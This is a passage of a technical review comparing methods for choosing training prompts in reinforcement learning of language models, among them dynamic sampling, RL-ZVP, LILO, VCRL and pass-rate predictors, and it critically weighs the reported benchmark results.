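The best-known evidence for dynamic sampling comes from *DAPO*, which reports a series of runs that trained Qwen2.5-32B and added one technique at a time. Plain GRPO scored 30% on the 2024 AIME, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem. The score rose to 42% after four changes to the handling of overlong responses, the limits on how far one update can change a token's probability, and the averaging of the loss. Dynamic sampling then raised it to 50%, the largest gain from any single technique.

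That gain is hard to interpret. Dynamic sampling was added last, so the table doesn't show its effect on plain GRPO. The exam has only 30 problems, so eight percentage points is between two and three problems. *DAPO* also plots progress against training steps without reporting how many rollouts each step required. According to *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, the number of sampling steps is typically several times (for example, five times) the number of training steps that such papers report.

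Le and colleagues did count rollouts when they added dynamic sampling to GRPO. They stopped training at two points, once after about as many rollouts as plain GRPO used and once after the same number of gradient steps. The last column gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks, with eight responses per question.

| Model and method | Gradient steps | Rollouts generated | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
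| 1.7B, plain GRPO | 672 | 172,032 | 31.1 |
| 1.7B, dynamic sampling, same rollouts | 320 | 172,032 | 30.6 |
| 1.7B, dynamic sampling, same steps | 672 | 421,888 | 32.9 |
| 8B, plain GRPO | 1,056 | 540,672 | 49.9 |
| 8B, dynamic sampling, limited rollouts | 32 | 827,392 | 35.1 |
| 8B, dynamic sampling, same steps | 1,056 | 2,859,008 | 49.6 |

With the same number of gradient steps, dynamic sampling improved the smaller model by 1.8 points but didn't help the larger one, even with more than five times as many rollouts. With the same number of rollouts, it was slightly worse than training without it for the smaller model and far worse for the larger one.

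The 8B result with limited rollouts is an extreme case. At first that model solved only about 2% of the problems in a batch, so filling one batch with mixed groups took about 50 times the normal number of rollouts. The run reached its rollout limit after 32 gradient steps, when the model had barely begun to train. If the longer run started the same way, the first 3% of its steps used 29% of its rollouts. A developer could avoid many of these rollouts by waiting to refill batches until the model solves a reasonable share of the problems.

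The number of rollouts is also an imperfect measure of training time. *DAPO* argues that when a system must wait for its longest responses anyway, generating extra ones alongside them adds little delay, and it found that dynamic sampling reached the same score sooner. Other systems may not have this spare capacity. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) assigned each group of processors a fixed share of the prompts. Any group that drew many zero-variance prompts had to keep sampling while the others stood idle. The researchers instead started with a batch of 80 prompts rather than 48 and dropped the zero-variance ones.

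### Dropping prompts without replacing them

Khatri and colleagues note that dynamic sampling has much the same effect as a larger batch. If 60% of groups are mixed, sampling 853 prompts and ignoring the unanimous groups leaves about 512 mixed ones, whether the developer calls this dynamic sampling or a larger batch. With the same number of rollouts, developers are therefore mostly choosing between many noisy updates (plain GRPO) and fewer, more precise ones (dynamic sampling).

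Their experiments suggest why the second option could help in a long training run. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems and fitted an S-shaped curve to its pass rate on held-out problems as computing time increased. The level where the curve flattens estimates the best pass rate the method can reach. This ceiling was 0.610 with 768 rollouts per batch and 0.645 with 2,048, although the larger batch improved more slowly at first. A gain from dynamic sampling, like the eight points in *DAPO*, might therefore come from the larger effective batch, but none of these experiments tests that directly.

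The researchers also tested dropping zero-variance prompts without replacing them, so that the software averages only over mixed groups. This raised the ceiling in a first comparison, with runs of up to 4,000 GPU-hours each. They then combined their best choices into one recipe and removed each in turn, using 16,000 GPU-hours per run. Putting the zero-variance prompts back made no clear difference to the ceiling. All the variants ended within 0.02 of each other, about as much as the ceiling varied when the researchers repeated the same run three times. The variants differed mostly in how quickly they approached the ceiling.

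In a smaller experiment, filtering led to slightly lower accuracy. Mohri, Globerson and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Learning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model with plain GRPO and with a version that discards groups whose samples all score the same and draws replacements. Plain GRPO averaged 71.2% accuracy on four benchmarks, and the filtered version averaged 70.6%. Nearly all of the gap came from old AIME problems, where the scores were 61.3% and 58.1%. Because of this result, the researchers used only unfiltered GRPO for their 4- and 8-billion-parameter models.

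This is weak evidence for keeping zero-variance prompts, and the researchers' own method doesn't train on them. It selects rollouts with a probability proportional to the size of the advantage divided by the square root of the length, so it never selects a rollout with an advantage of zero. The method reached 74.0% on ordinary GRPO batches without replacement sampling, the best average for that model, but only 69.8% with replacement sampling. If these differences are more than noise, they are evidence against sampling replacements, not against skipping zero-variance prompts.

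Zhang and Stratos (2026), in *ReNCE*, found a case where stricter filtering helped. Their method splits each group into its highest-scoring rollouts and the rest, then trains the model to make the highest-scoring ones more likely relative to the others. Qwen3-4B averaged 58.9% on six maths benchmarks when they dropped little more than the unanimous groups, and 63.0% when they also dropped every prompt that the model solved more than half the time.

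The same stricter rule did not improve the algorithm from *DAPO*, which scored 61.5% with the rule and 61.8% without it. Zhang and Stratos suggest that a group with many right answers and few wrong ones offers too little contrast for their method, while normalised advantages make *DAPO*'s algorithm less sensitive to such groups. The right cut-off may therefore depend on the training algorithm. Even the four-point gain is uncertain, because they report standard deviations of 6.6 to 9.6 points across four repeated evaluations.

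### What laboratories do

Several laboratories that published training reports in 2025 filter out zero-variance prompts. Khatri and colleagues list ByteDance's Seed1.5-Thinking and MiniMax-M1 among the models whose developers dropped them, and describe the recipe for Mistral's Magistral as similar to the one in *DAPO*. They also point out that such reports, including those on Magistral and Kimi k1.5, describe a recipe without extensive experiments showing that its choices beat the alternatives. The popularity of filtering is therefore weak evidence of how much it helps.

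An alternative to discarding unanimous groups is to produce fewer of them. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes an attempt to do this while training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Widening the range of responses that the model explored cut the rate of unanimous groups by 17%, and after several such measures about 5% of groups were still unanimous.

One way to get more mixed groups is to sample more rollouts per prompt. At a pass rate of 0.01, a group of 64 is mixed 47% of the time, compared with 8% for a group of eight. But the larger group requires eight times as many rollouts, and the expected number of successes per rollout stays at 0.01. Khatri and colleagues varied the group size from 8 to 32 while holding the total number of rollouts fixed, and the curves hardly changed. This suggests that lowering the zero-variance rate has limited value if it means sampling fewer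 prompts.

*Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adjusts the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, according to each prompt's history. A higher temperature can uncover a rare success on a hard prompt, but on an easy prompt it may make the scores vary by causing mistakes the model would seldom make at its usual temperature.

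*Prompt replay* reuses prompts that gave mixed results earlier in training. This greatly reduced the number of zero-variance prompts. Accuracy rose faster than in the baseline run, but then levelled off, and the two runs converged. Other methods try to predict which prompts will have zero variance before sampling them in full.

### Learning from unanimous groups

Le and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't discard these prompts at all. The verifier has established that every answer in the group is right, or that every answer is wrong, and GRPO ignores this only because it compares rollouts with one another. Their method, RL-ZVP, leaves mixed groups unchanged and gives each token in a unanimous group its own advantage:

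- all right: A = αH
- all wrong: A = −α(H_max − H)

H is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities at that position, so it is high where the model was unsure what to write. H_max is the highest entropy in the response, and α is a constant, usually 0.1. For example, suppose α is 0.1 and three tokens have entropies of 0, 0.5 and 2, where 2 is the highest in the response. If all the answers in the group are right, the tokens' advantages are 0, +0.05 and +0.2. If all are wrong, they are −0.2, −0.15 and 0.

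The formula is based on the idea that high-entropy tokens tend to mark points where a solution could go in several directions. RL-ZVP reinforces the choices made at those points after a success and gives little reinforcement to routine text. It penalises those choices least after a failure, so that the model can still try them again.

There is some evidence that such tokens matter. When *EP-GRPO* (2026) replaced the highest-entropy 5% of tokens in a model's solutions, accuracy fell more than 3.5 times as much as when it replaced the lowest-entropy 5%. This shows that these tokens affect the answer, but it doesn't show that the model chose them well.

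In experiments by Le and colleagues, RL-ZVP generated exactly as many rollouts as plain GRPO but reached higher average accuracy: 33.9% versus 31.1% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, and 55.1% versus 49.9% for the 8-billion-parameter one. RL-ZVP also beat dynamic sampling at equal numbers of gradient steps. However, the larger model's accuracy fell sharply during the first 200 steps of the plain GRPO run, so part of the 5.2-point gain may come from avoiding that drop.

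The researchers then removed parts of the method in turn, using the smaller model and three of the benchmarks.

| Version | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 46.8 |
| RL-ZVP, α = 0.1 | 49.9 |
| Without all-wrong groups | 47.8 |
| Without all-right groups | 47.3 |
| Advantages of +1 and −1 in place of entropy weights | 46.9 |
| α = 0.05 | 46.8 |
| α = 0.2 | 48.2 |
| α = 0.3 | 45.8 |

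Telling the model that a whole group was right or wrong alone gave almost no improvement over GRPO. The benefit appeared only when entropy also determined how much each token counted, and it disappeared when α was halved. About 70% of the improvement over GRPO came from one benchmark, AMC23.

Tests by other researchers have been less favourable. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) added RL-ZVP to a version of GRPO that already replayed useful prompts, and trained two small Qwen3.5 models. Scores on text, image and video tasks rose by 0.1 to 0.3 points. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) trained only on groups with zero advantage and found that its own method beat RL-ZVP by 3.2 percentage points on average. Both papers, like the original RL-ZVP paper, promote their own methods.

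### The risk of rewarding something other than correctness

*Beyond Entropy* also objects to the principle behind RL-ZVP. Entropy measures the model's uncertainty, which can come from facing an important choice or from confusion. Suppose the model takes a wrong turn in a solution, corrects the mistake and reaches the right answer. If the rest of the group is also right, RL-ZVP may reinforce the wrong turn more strongly than the routine steps around it. In an all-wrong group, the uncertain step that ruined the solution may receive the smallest penalty, while correct and confident algebra receives the largest. The harm to that algebra is limited, because a token with a probability near 1 has a very small gradient.

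Graded rewards can cause a similar problem even when a method doesn't treat unanimous groups specially. Zhang and Stratos give a right answer 1 point, a wrong answer in the required box 0.1 and a wrong answer outside it 0. Rewards can then vary within a group that has no right answers. If no more than half of the group's answers are boxed, the prompt passes their filter, and the method treats the boxed wrong answers as positive examples. This may help the model learn the format early in training, but it doesn't teach the model to solve the problem.

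A baseline that doesn't depend on the current group avoids both difficulties. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* samples one response per prompt and compares its reward with a running estimate of the prompt's pass rate. If that estimate is 0.9, a success has an advantage of +0.1 and a failure has −0.9, before rescaling across the batch. Eight successes in a row would each still have a nonzero advantage, and the sign of the advantage would depend only on correctness.

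With Qwen3-8B, the accuracy of single responses was 56.0% for this method and 55.7% for GRPO. Taking the most common of 32 answers raised accuracy to 63.8% for this method and 60.4% for GRPO. The method also samples uncertain prompts more often, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline.

Theory suggests that learning from prompts whose samples all score the same should help little when the pass rate is near 0 or 1. In a one-parameter policy with an exact baseline, failures supply only 1% of the expected update at a pass rate of 0.01. A real language model can fail in many ways, and penalising one wrong answer may just shift probability to another.

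An all-wrong group may therefore need outside help. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* describes two methods that use a teacher. ReLIFT trains the model on a teacher's solutions to the hardest questions, and RSTG trains it to imitate a teacher whenever a whole group fails. Steering vectors can also get a success from a model that keeps failing. All-right groups are easier to handle, because a prompt that has become easy usually stays easy. Khatri and colleagues permanently removed prompts once their pass rate reached 0.9, and in their first round of tests this raised the performance ceiling.

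## How do curricula keep training on problems a model solves only sometimes?

A batch with no zero-variance prompts can still consist mostly of problems that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. A curriculum is a rule for deciding which problems a model trains on at each stage. Curricula based on pass rate favour the problems in between. Each update changes the policy, so they have to keep finding out which problems those are. The usual loop has four steps:

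1. Sample several rollouts for each candidate prompt and estimate its pass rate under the current policy.
2. Build the training batch mainly from prompts with intermediate pass rates.
3. Update the policy.
4. Estimate the pass rates again and return to the second step.

Dynamic sampling is the loosest version of this loop, since it drops only the groups that are all right or all wrong.

### One prompt, from a pass rate of 0.05 to 0.95

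A policy might solve a prompt 5% of the time when training starts and 95% of the time when it ends. The test in the table's last column is stricter than dynamic sampling and keeps a group of 16 rollouts only if between 5 and 11 are right.

| Pass rate | Reward variance | Chance that 16 rollouts are mixed | Chance that 5 to 11 of them are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.56 | 0.001 |
| 0.25 | 0.188 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
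| 0.5 | 0.25 | over 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 0.75 | 0.188 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| 0.95 | 0.048 | 0.56 | 0.001 |

The period when the prompt is most useful can be short. If the one-parameter policy trained on this prompt alone, following the exact slope of p, its pass rate would take about 50 units of time to rise from 0.05 to 0.95, and would be between 0.25 and 0.75 for only about 10 of them.

Suppose a developer measures every pass rate once, before training, and sorts the problems from easy to hard. This prompt goes near the end. Practice on related problems may raise its pass rate to 0.5 long before training reaches it. By the time it is used, the pass rate may be 0.95, and 44% of its groups would be unanimous. If practice on the earlier problems didn't help, the pass rate will still be 0.05. The original ranking is the same in both cases, so the developer can't use it to tell which has happened.

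Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) observed this drift in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*. They saved the batches their filter chose during a training run and tested the starting and finished models on them. The model in training failed about half the time throughout, but the other two failed more often on later batches than on earlier ones, so the filter had been choosing harder problems as the model improved. Foster and colleagues saw a similar shift with their selection method, LILO. On MATH, a set of 12,000 competition problems, LILO first picked questions with short reference solutions and gradually moved to questions with longer ones, although it doesn't use those solutions to choose.

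Bae and colleagues also compared fixed and updated estimates of pass rates by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO, aiming for problems with pass rates between 0.2 and 0.8. Plain GRPO averaged 26.3% on five maths benchmarks. Choosing the problems once, from the starting model's pass rates, also gave 26.3%, and putting them in order of difficulty gave 26.7%. A filter that re-estimated pass rates throughout training reached 29.8%.

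Fixed estimates from a stronger, 7-billion-parameter model gave 28.4% without ordering and 27.8% with it. Problems that are moderately difficult for the stronger model are hard for the starting model, so they may suit the policy better later in training.

### Taking the best of a larger pool

LILO ranks candidate questions by p(1 − p), where p is the estimated pass rate. In Foster and colleagues' PPO runs, each training step began with eight attempts at each of 256 questions. LILO then kept the 64 questions with the highest scores and trained on the attempts it already had for them.

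The researchers added LILO to PPO and VinePPO to train Rho-Math-1B, and to GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B. VinePPO is a version of PPO that replaces the critic with extra rollouts started partway through a response. GSM8K has about 8,000 grade-school problems, and ORZ57K has 57,000 questions from several sources. The last column shows how many times fewer training steps each run needed with LILO to match the best accuracy of the run without it.

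| Algorithm and training set | Test accuracy without LILO (%) | With LILO (%) | Reduction in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, MATH | 19.1 | 21.8 | 2.5 times |
| PPO, GSM8K | 51.1 | 53.2 | 1.9 times |
| VinePPO, MATH | 22.8 | 24.9 | 3.2 times |
| VinePPO, GSM8K | 53.2 | 55.9 | 3.3 times |
| GRPO, ORZ57K | 35.5 | 37.1 | 1.5 times |

These reductions in steps don't account for sampling the larger pool. A PPO step took 220 seconds without LILO and 280 with it, so 2.5 times fewer steps meant about half the training time. VinePPO already generates hundreds of rollouts per question, and LILO added only 50 seconds to a 2,000-second step. The comparison is least favourable for GRPO, where LILO quadrupled the rollouts in each step. Reaching the same accuracy took 1.5 times fewer steps but about 2.7 times as many rollouts. Learned predictors of the pass rate could avoid some of this sampling.

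Part of the benefit may also come from the extra rollouts. When Foster and colleagues trained PPO on four times as many samples without selecting among them, its accuracy could rival that of PPO with LILO, but training was much slower because computing updates takes longer than generating responses. In that setting, selection mainly saves time otherwise spent training on less useful samples.

They also measured whether questions with higher reward variance produced larger gradients. On MATH, the correlation between the variance, p(1 − p), and the squared length of the gradient was 0.71 for PPO. For GRPO, it was 0.42 without division by the standard deviation and 0.38 with it. The division barely weakened the correlation, though their theory predicts that none should remain. This fits the finite-group correction by Okonkwo and colleagues, in which division boosts rare successes much less when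 groups are small.

LILO became less effective late in training on GSM8K. As accuracy on the training questions approached 95%, a pool four times the size of the batch no longer contained enough questions that the model solved only sometimes. Doubling the pool for VinePPO fixed this and improved the final result. Finding useful questions therefore takes more compute as the model masters its training set.

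Having plenty of such questions doesn't guarantee progress either. Foster and colleagues used LILO to continue training Oat-Zero-1.5B, which other researchers had already trained heavily with reinforcement learning on the same dataset. LILO still found batches with high reward variance, but accuracy barely improved. Foster and colleagues suggest that the model may have lacked capacity, overfitted, or forgotten old questions while learning new ones.

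Even in the successful runs, LILO did not help the model generalise better. On GSM8K, accuracy was near 95% on training questions but below 60% on test questions. At the same training accuracy, runs with and without LILO had roughly the same test accuracy. LILO raised both accuracies faster and, in most cases, further.

### How narrow should the range be?

Where LILO ranks candidates, Bae and colleagues set limits on the pass rate. Each of their training steps needs 16 prompts with 16 rollouts each. The system works on many prompts in parallel, starting with those it has used least, and keeps each group whose pass rate falls within the limits. Once it has 16 groups, it cancels whatever is still running. (This may favour problems with short solutions, since long responses finish last.)

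The table shows average accuracy on the five benchmarks for the 3-billion-parameter model.

| Groups kept | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All (plain GRPO) | 26.3 |
| All except those with no right answers | 24.9 |
| All except those with only right answers | 24.2 |
| Pass rate above 0 and below 1 | 28.1 |
| Between 0.1 and 0.9 | 28.4 |
| Between 0.2 and 0.8 | 29.8 |
| Between 0.3 and 0.7 | 30.1 |
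| Between 0.4 and 0.6 | 29.9 |

(The paper prints 27.3 as the average for pass rates above 0 and below 1, but the five scores it lists average 28.1.)

Narrowing the range to between 0.3 and 0.7 raised the model's score about two points more than dropping unanimous groups alone did. The narrower range also helped a 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 39.6% with plain GRPO, 39.9% with unanimous groups dropped, and 41.8% with the narrower range.

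Dropping only the all-wrong groups or only the all-right groups lowered accuracy, but dropping both raised it. This pattern is harder to explain. Chance could account for some of it, since the 3-billion-parameter model's largest gain on AIME, from 3.3% to 13.3%, amounts to three more correct answers out of 30.

The rewards in this experiment also complicate the comparison with plain GRPO. A response could earn up to one point each for giving the right answer, following the required format and staying in English. A group with no right answers could still produce updates based on format or language. Filtering on correctness removes such groups too, even though they can provide a training signal.

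A very narrow range also takes a lot of compute. With 16 rollouts, a pass rate strictly between 0.4 and 0.6 means 7, 8 or 9 correct answers. A prompt with a true pass rate of 0.5 falls in that range only 55% of the time, compared with 92% for the range from 0.3 to 0.7. Bae and colleagues found that the narrowest filter overtook plain GRPO's best validation result in less than half as many steps, but needed so many rollouts to fill each batch that training could take longer overall.

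They justify the preference for intermediate pass rates with a theorem about the distance between the initial policy and the best policy that training could reach. The best policy depends on β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the initial one. For a prompt with pass rate p, they conclude that

distance ≥ p(1 − p) / (2β²)

where the distance is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The right-hand side is highest at a pass rate of 0.5. The proof, however, assumes that 1/β is much smaller than 1, which means a very strong penalty, and developers usually choose a weak one. At β = 0.1, the exact distance is 4.3 for a pass rate of 0.5, although the formula puts it at no less than 12.5. For a pass rate of 0.05 it is 6.5, so by this measure the harder prompt has more to teach. The distance also describes how far the policy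 could move, not how quickly training would move it. The experiments are better evidence for the filter than this theorem is.

### Using the same prompts again

Finding a useful prompt can take 16 rollouts, so a developer may want to train on it more than once. *VCRL* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) combines a variance filter with a memory bank of such prompts. The filter divides the reward variance of each prompt's group of rollouts by the maximum for a group of that size, so an even split of right and wrong answers scores 1. A prompt must score at least 0.3 during the first 20 training steps and at least 0.8 after that. With 16 rollouts, these thresholds require 2 to 14 right answers at first and 5 to 11 later. The later threshold keeps the same groups as the pass-rate range of 0.3 to 0.7 in the experiments by Bae and colleagues.

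The methods differ in how they replace rejected prompts. When VCRL rejects some of the 128 prompts it draws, it takes replacements from its memory bank, samples new responses to them and trains on those responses. VCRL adds prompts that pass the test to the bank and can replay each one at most twice.

A priority score determines which prompts leave the bank first. It starts as the normalised variance, and at each step the system replaces it with 0.9 times its old value plus 0.1 times the number of steps since it last used the prompt. After ten steps, one more step in the bank adds about 0.65 to the score, while the difference in score between a group with 8 right answers and one with 5 has shrunk to about 0.05. The bank therefore mostly returns the prompts that have waited longest.

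Jiang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models for 500 steps on 17,000 maths problems. The methods they compared include GSPO, a variant of GRPO that limits how far an update can change the probability of a whole response rather than that of each token. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks, with 16 responses per question.

| Method | 4-billion-parameter model (%) | 8-billion-parameter model (%) |
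|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.7 | 33.0 |
| GRPO | 41.8 | 50.3 |
| *DAPO* | 40.6 | 49.4 |
| GSPO | 40.1 | 53.1 |
| GRPO with the variance filter | 44.7 | 52.7 |
| GRPO with the filter and memory bank (VCRL) | 49.4 | 57.8 |

The filter added 2 to 3 points to GRPO, and replay from the memory bank added about 5 more. On its own, the filter did slightly worse than GSPO in the larger model. VCRL also samples new responses for replacements, so it can generate nearly twice as many rollouts per step as plain GRPO. Because the comparison holds the number of steps constant, it doesn't show how much VCRL would gain over GRPO with the same number of rollouts.

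Replay worked less well for Foster and colleagues, who filled half of each batch from a buffer of questions with high reward variance and chose the other half at random. The model overfitted to the buffered questions whether they refreshed the buffer every 50, 10 or 5 steps. They avoided this only by choosing new questions at every step.

*Prompt replay* also stores prompts without their old responses. It saves those with pass rates between 0.25 and 0.75 and prioritizes the ones nearest 0.5. In the main experiments, up to three quarters of a batch could come from the buffer, and a prompt could be reused up to 15 times, at least 10 steps apart. The method estimates difficulty from normal training results, so it needs no extra rollouts. Its early advantage over ordinary training disappeared, which the paper attributes to overly aggressive reuse.

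The limit of two replays may help explain why VCRL avoided this, but the experiments used different models and data, so they don't isolate the effect. *Prompt replay* points out two further risks of heavy reuse. The model may get worse at problems it has already mastered, because they no longer appear in training, and hard problems may never become solvable if the system stops trying them. The method therefore fills the rest of each batch from the whole dataset.

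### Mixing variance, diversity and chance

Leng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MMR1*, made random sampling a larger part of the design. They trained models to answer questions about images, such as geometry diagrams and charts. Half of each batch came uniformly from the training set. For the other half, the chance of choosing a prompt was proportional to

0.8 × p(1 − p) + 0.2 × D

where p is the estimated pass rate and D measures how different the texts of the rollouts are, for example by how few phrases they share.

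This weighting makes unsolved prompts less frequent, whereas a cut-off would remove them. Suppose two prompts both have a diversity score of 0.5, and the model solves one half the time and the other never. Their overall scores are 0.3 and 0.1, so the unsolved prompt appears a third as often as the other in the weighted half of the batch, and equally often in the random half.

Leng and colleagues argue that diversity supports reward variance. They split the variance into a part that remains when the reasoning is fixed and a part that arises because different lines of reasoning have different chances of success. The split is correct, but p(1 − p) already measures both parts together, and diverse responses that are all wrong still have no reward variance. Liu and colleagues may offer a better argument for the diversity score. They found that models were more likely to improve later when their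 errors on a problem were more diverse.

Their Variance–Progress Theorem gives a minimum gain from one training step on one prompt:

expected gain ≥ (η · c / 4) · Var(R)

Here η is the learning rate, which must be small enough, and Var(R) is the reward variance. The theorem assumes that the squared length of the gradient is at least c · Var(R) for some positive constant c. It therefore assumes that high variance comes with a large gradient, and proves that the noise in a small step won't cancel the resulting progress. No positive c would work for a verifier that scored answers at random.

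Even with a reliable verifier, no single large value of c holds for every prompt. In the one-parameter policy, the squared gradient is the square of the reward variance, so c can be at most 0.25 for a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5 and at most 0.0475 for one with a pass rate of 0.05. The gain from a small step is about 28 times larger for the first prompt, although its variance is only about 5 times larger. The theorem also doesn't cover how training on one prompt affects progress on other problems.

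In the main comparison, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 51.8% on five benchmarks after GRPO and 52.9% after GRPO with this sampling method. Leng and colleagues also varied the settings in smaller experiments:

| What they changed | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Weighted share of the batch: 20%, 50%, 80%, 100% | 51.5, 51.7, 52.0, 51.7 |
| Steps between score updates: 4, 7, 14, 28, 35, 56 | 51.2, 51.5, 52.3, 51.7, 52.2, 50.9 |
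| Rollouts per prompt: 8, 16, 32 | 51.7, 51.3, 51.6 |
| Weight on p(1 − p): 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1 (the rest on diversity) | 51.0, 51.5, 51.7, 52.3, 51.2 |

Only 4 of these 15 settings beat the 51.8% for plain GRPO in the main comparison. The set-ups may not match exactly, but the results suggest that the benefit is small or sensitive to the settings. They also give little support to the claim that a random share is necessary, since removing it left the average at 51.7%. Combining variance with diversity beat using either alone, but by about one point at most. The lowest score in the table came from waiting 56 steps to update the estimates, which fits the idea that they become outdated.

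During training, some prompts moved from low scores to high ones between updates, and others moved from high to low. As the model improved, fewer prompts kept a very high score, and most ended up near the middle of the range. Rescoring all of the about 15,000 training prompts with 32 rollouts each required around 480,000 responses per update. To reduce this computation, Leng and colleagues suggest updating the scores less often or rescoring only some prompts.

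Leng and colleagues report that this method produces larger gradients than random sampling, which they interpret as a stronger signal. Jiang and colleagues also cite gradient size as evidence for VCRL, but they report smaller, steadier gradients than with plain GRPO and interpret them as greater stability.

VCRL may keep training on problems the model solves only sometimes partly because it drops lopsided groups, in which nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail. Under GRPO, a single success among 16 rollouts gets an advantage of 3.87, while each success in a group with 5 gets only 1.48. The method behind MMR1 keeps the lopsided groups. Accuracy on new problems is a better test of these methods than the size of the gradient.

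### Ordering problems by their structure

A curriculum can also sort problems by their features, without measuring pass rates. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial problems whose difficulty could be set exactly. Some were arithmetic word problems, where difficulty meant the number of reasoning steps or the number of quantities to combine. Others were puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie, where difficulty meant the number of characters.

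One study trained six models, with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, and tested them on problems harder than any they had trained on. It compared random order with four other schedules, including easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy, using the same number of updates for each. None of the four consistently beat random order.

The table shows results after GRPO for word problems that needed at least 11 reasoning steps. The models had trained only on problems with 1 to 5 steps.

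| Model | Before training (%) | Random order (%) | Easy to hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | 3 | 27 | 28 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 44 | 87 | 87 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 | 28 | 30 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69 | 75 | 76 |

This result is evidence against sorting problems by a fixed measure of difficulty, but it doesn't directly test selection by current pass rate. A problem's number of steps is the same for every model and throughout training, while its pass rate depends on the model and changes as the model trains. Before training, Llama3.2-1B solved 39% of the five-step problems, Llama3.2-3B solved 75% and Qwen3-1.7B solved 98%. Qwen3-1.7B's average accuracy was at least 97% at all five training levels. Its average reward variance could therefore be no higher than 0.03 at any level, so changing the order could do little to give it more informative problems.

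The schedules also changed only the timing of each difficulty level, while LILO and VCRL change which problems the model trains on and can leave some out for long periods. Mordig and colleagues add that a curriculum might affect how quickly a model learns rather than its final accuracy, which matters here because several of the gains from pass-rate selection are in speed.

### Tasks without a right answer

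A curriculum can also use the variance of graded scores, such as those Kim and colleagues use for open-ended instructions. Bae and colleagues extended their own theory to such rewards. If the scores follow a bell curve, the distance between the initial policy and the best one is exactly Var(R) / (2β²), even when the penalty is weak. By this measure, a developer should choose the prompts whose scores vary most.

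In LLM-as-a-Tutor, Kim and colleagues rewrite prompts to spread out the scores, instead of only searching for prompts whose scores already vary. Suppose a prompt asks for a polite email declining an invitation, and all eight responses score 95 out of 100. A rewritten prompt might also require the email to propose another date, mention a previous meeting and stay under 60 words. Some responses would probably meet all these requirements and others would miss one or two, so GRPO would have different scores to compare.

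Rewriting prompts could keep a familiar task useful after the model has mastered the original version. When LILO ran short of questions on GSM8K, it could only search a larger pool. But rewriting a prompt also changes what the model learns to do, and an instruction that separates good responses from bad ones may be unlike anything a user would ask. The spread in scores must also reflect real differences in quality, not inconsistent scoring.

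## Can informative prompts be found without sampling every prompt in full?

A developer can measure a prompt's reward variance directly only by generating rollouts, which uses the compute that selection is supposed to save. LILO, for example, quadrupled the number of rollouts in each GRPO step. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model took about 290 seconds to generate responses for one batch of 256 maths problems, and that dynamic sampling took about 3.6 times as long.

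Developers can avoid some of the sampling by predicting each prompt's pass rate from earlier results, or by sampling a few rollouts per prompt and continuing only with the promising prompts. If training on rollouts takes more compute than generating them, they can also generate many and train on a few.

### A small model that predicts pass rates

Qu and colleagues train a small network alongside the policy to predict which prompts it will solve only sometimes. Their method is called Generalizable Predictive Prompt Selection (GPS), and the network has about 20 million parameters. Each training step goes as follows:

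1. One part of the network reads the previous batch. Its input is an embedding of each prompt and the share of the prompt's eight rollouts that were right. From these it produces a probability distribution over a vector called the difficulty context, which is meant to capture the current state of the policy.
2. Another part combines samples of this vector with the embedding of every prompt in the pool, and outputs a predicted pass rate for each.
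3. The software chooses 256 prompts, the policy answers each one eight times, and GRPO updates the policy.
4. The network trains on the new results.

In the last step, the network learns to match the pass rates just observed. Its training objective also penalises the difference between the contexts it infers from the previous batch and from the new one. This penalty trains it to predict how the policy changes between steps.

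The network needs this context because a prompt's text reveals little about its difficulty. When Qu and colleagues kept the policy fixed and estimated each prompt's pass rate from the pass rates of similar prompts, their estimates had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the true rates. Separate records for each prompt would not be enough either, because training makes about one pass through the 40,315 maths problems and most prompts have little or no history.

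The researchers prove that the best possible predictor using the results of all prompts is at least as accurate as the best one using only a prompt's own results. The theorem doesn't show how close a small network comes to the best possible predictor. In practice, predicted and observed pass rates were clearly correlated within a few training steps, and the correlation grew as results accumulated. The correlation was also consistently higher than with MoPPS, an earlier method from the same group that keeps a separate estimate for each prompt.

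GPS chooses the batch that maximises

Σ −(p̂ − 0.5)² + λ · D

where p̂ is a prompt's predicted pass rate. The first term equals the predicted reward variance, p̂(1 − p̂), minus 0.25, so it ranks prompts just as LILO does. D adds up the distances between the embeddings of the chosen prompts, and between those and the embeddings of the previous batch, and λ sets how much this variety counts. Removing D caused a substantial drop in performance, so accurate prediction is only part of the reason GPS works.

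The table shows average accuracy and training time for models trained on maths problems and on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. GRESO and MoPPS also use past results to choose prompts.

| Method | Maths, 1.5B | Maths, 7B | Countdown, 4B | Countdown, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | 54.9%, 16 h | 65.5%, 40 h | 62.5%, 2.9 h | 62.9%, 4.3 h |
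| GRESO | 55.2%, 27 h | 65.8%, 53 h | 63.8%, 4.9 h | 64.6%, 6.2 h |
| MoPPS | 55.4%, 17 h | 65.9%, 42 h | 63.4%, 2.8 h | 65.7%, 4.3 h |
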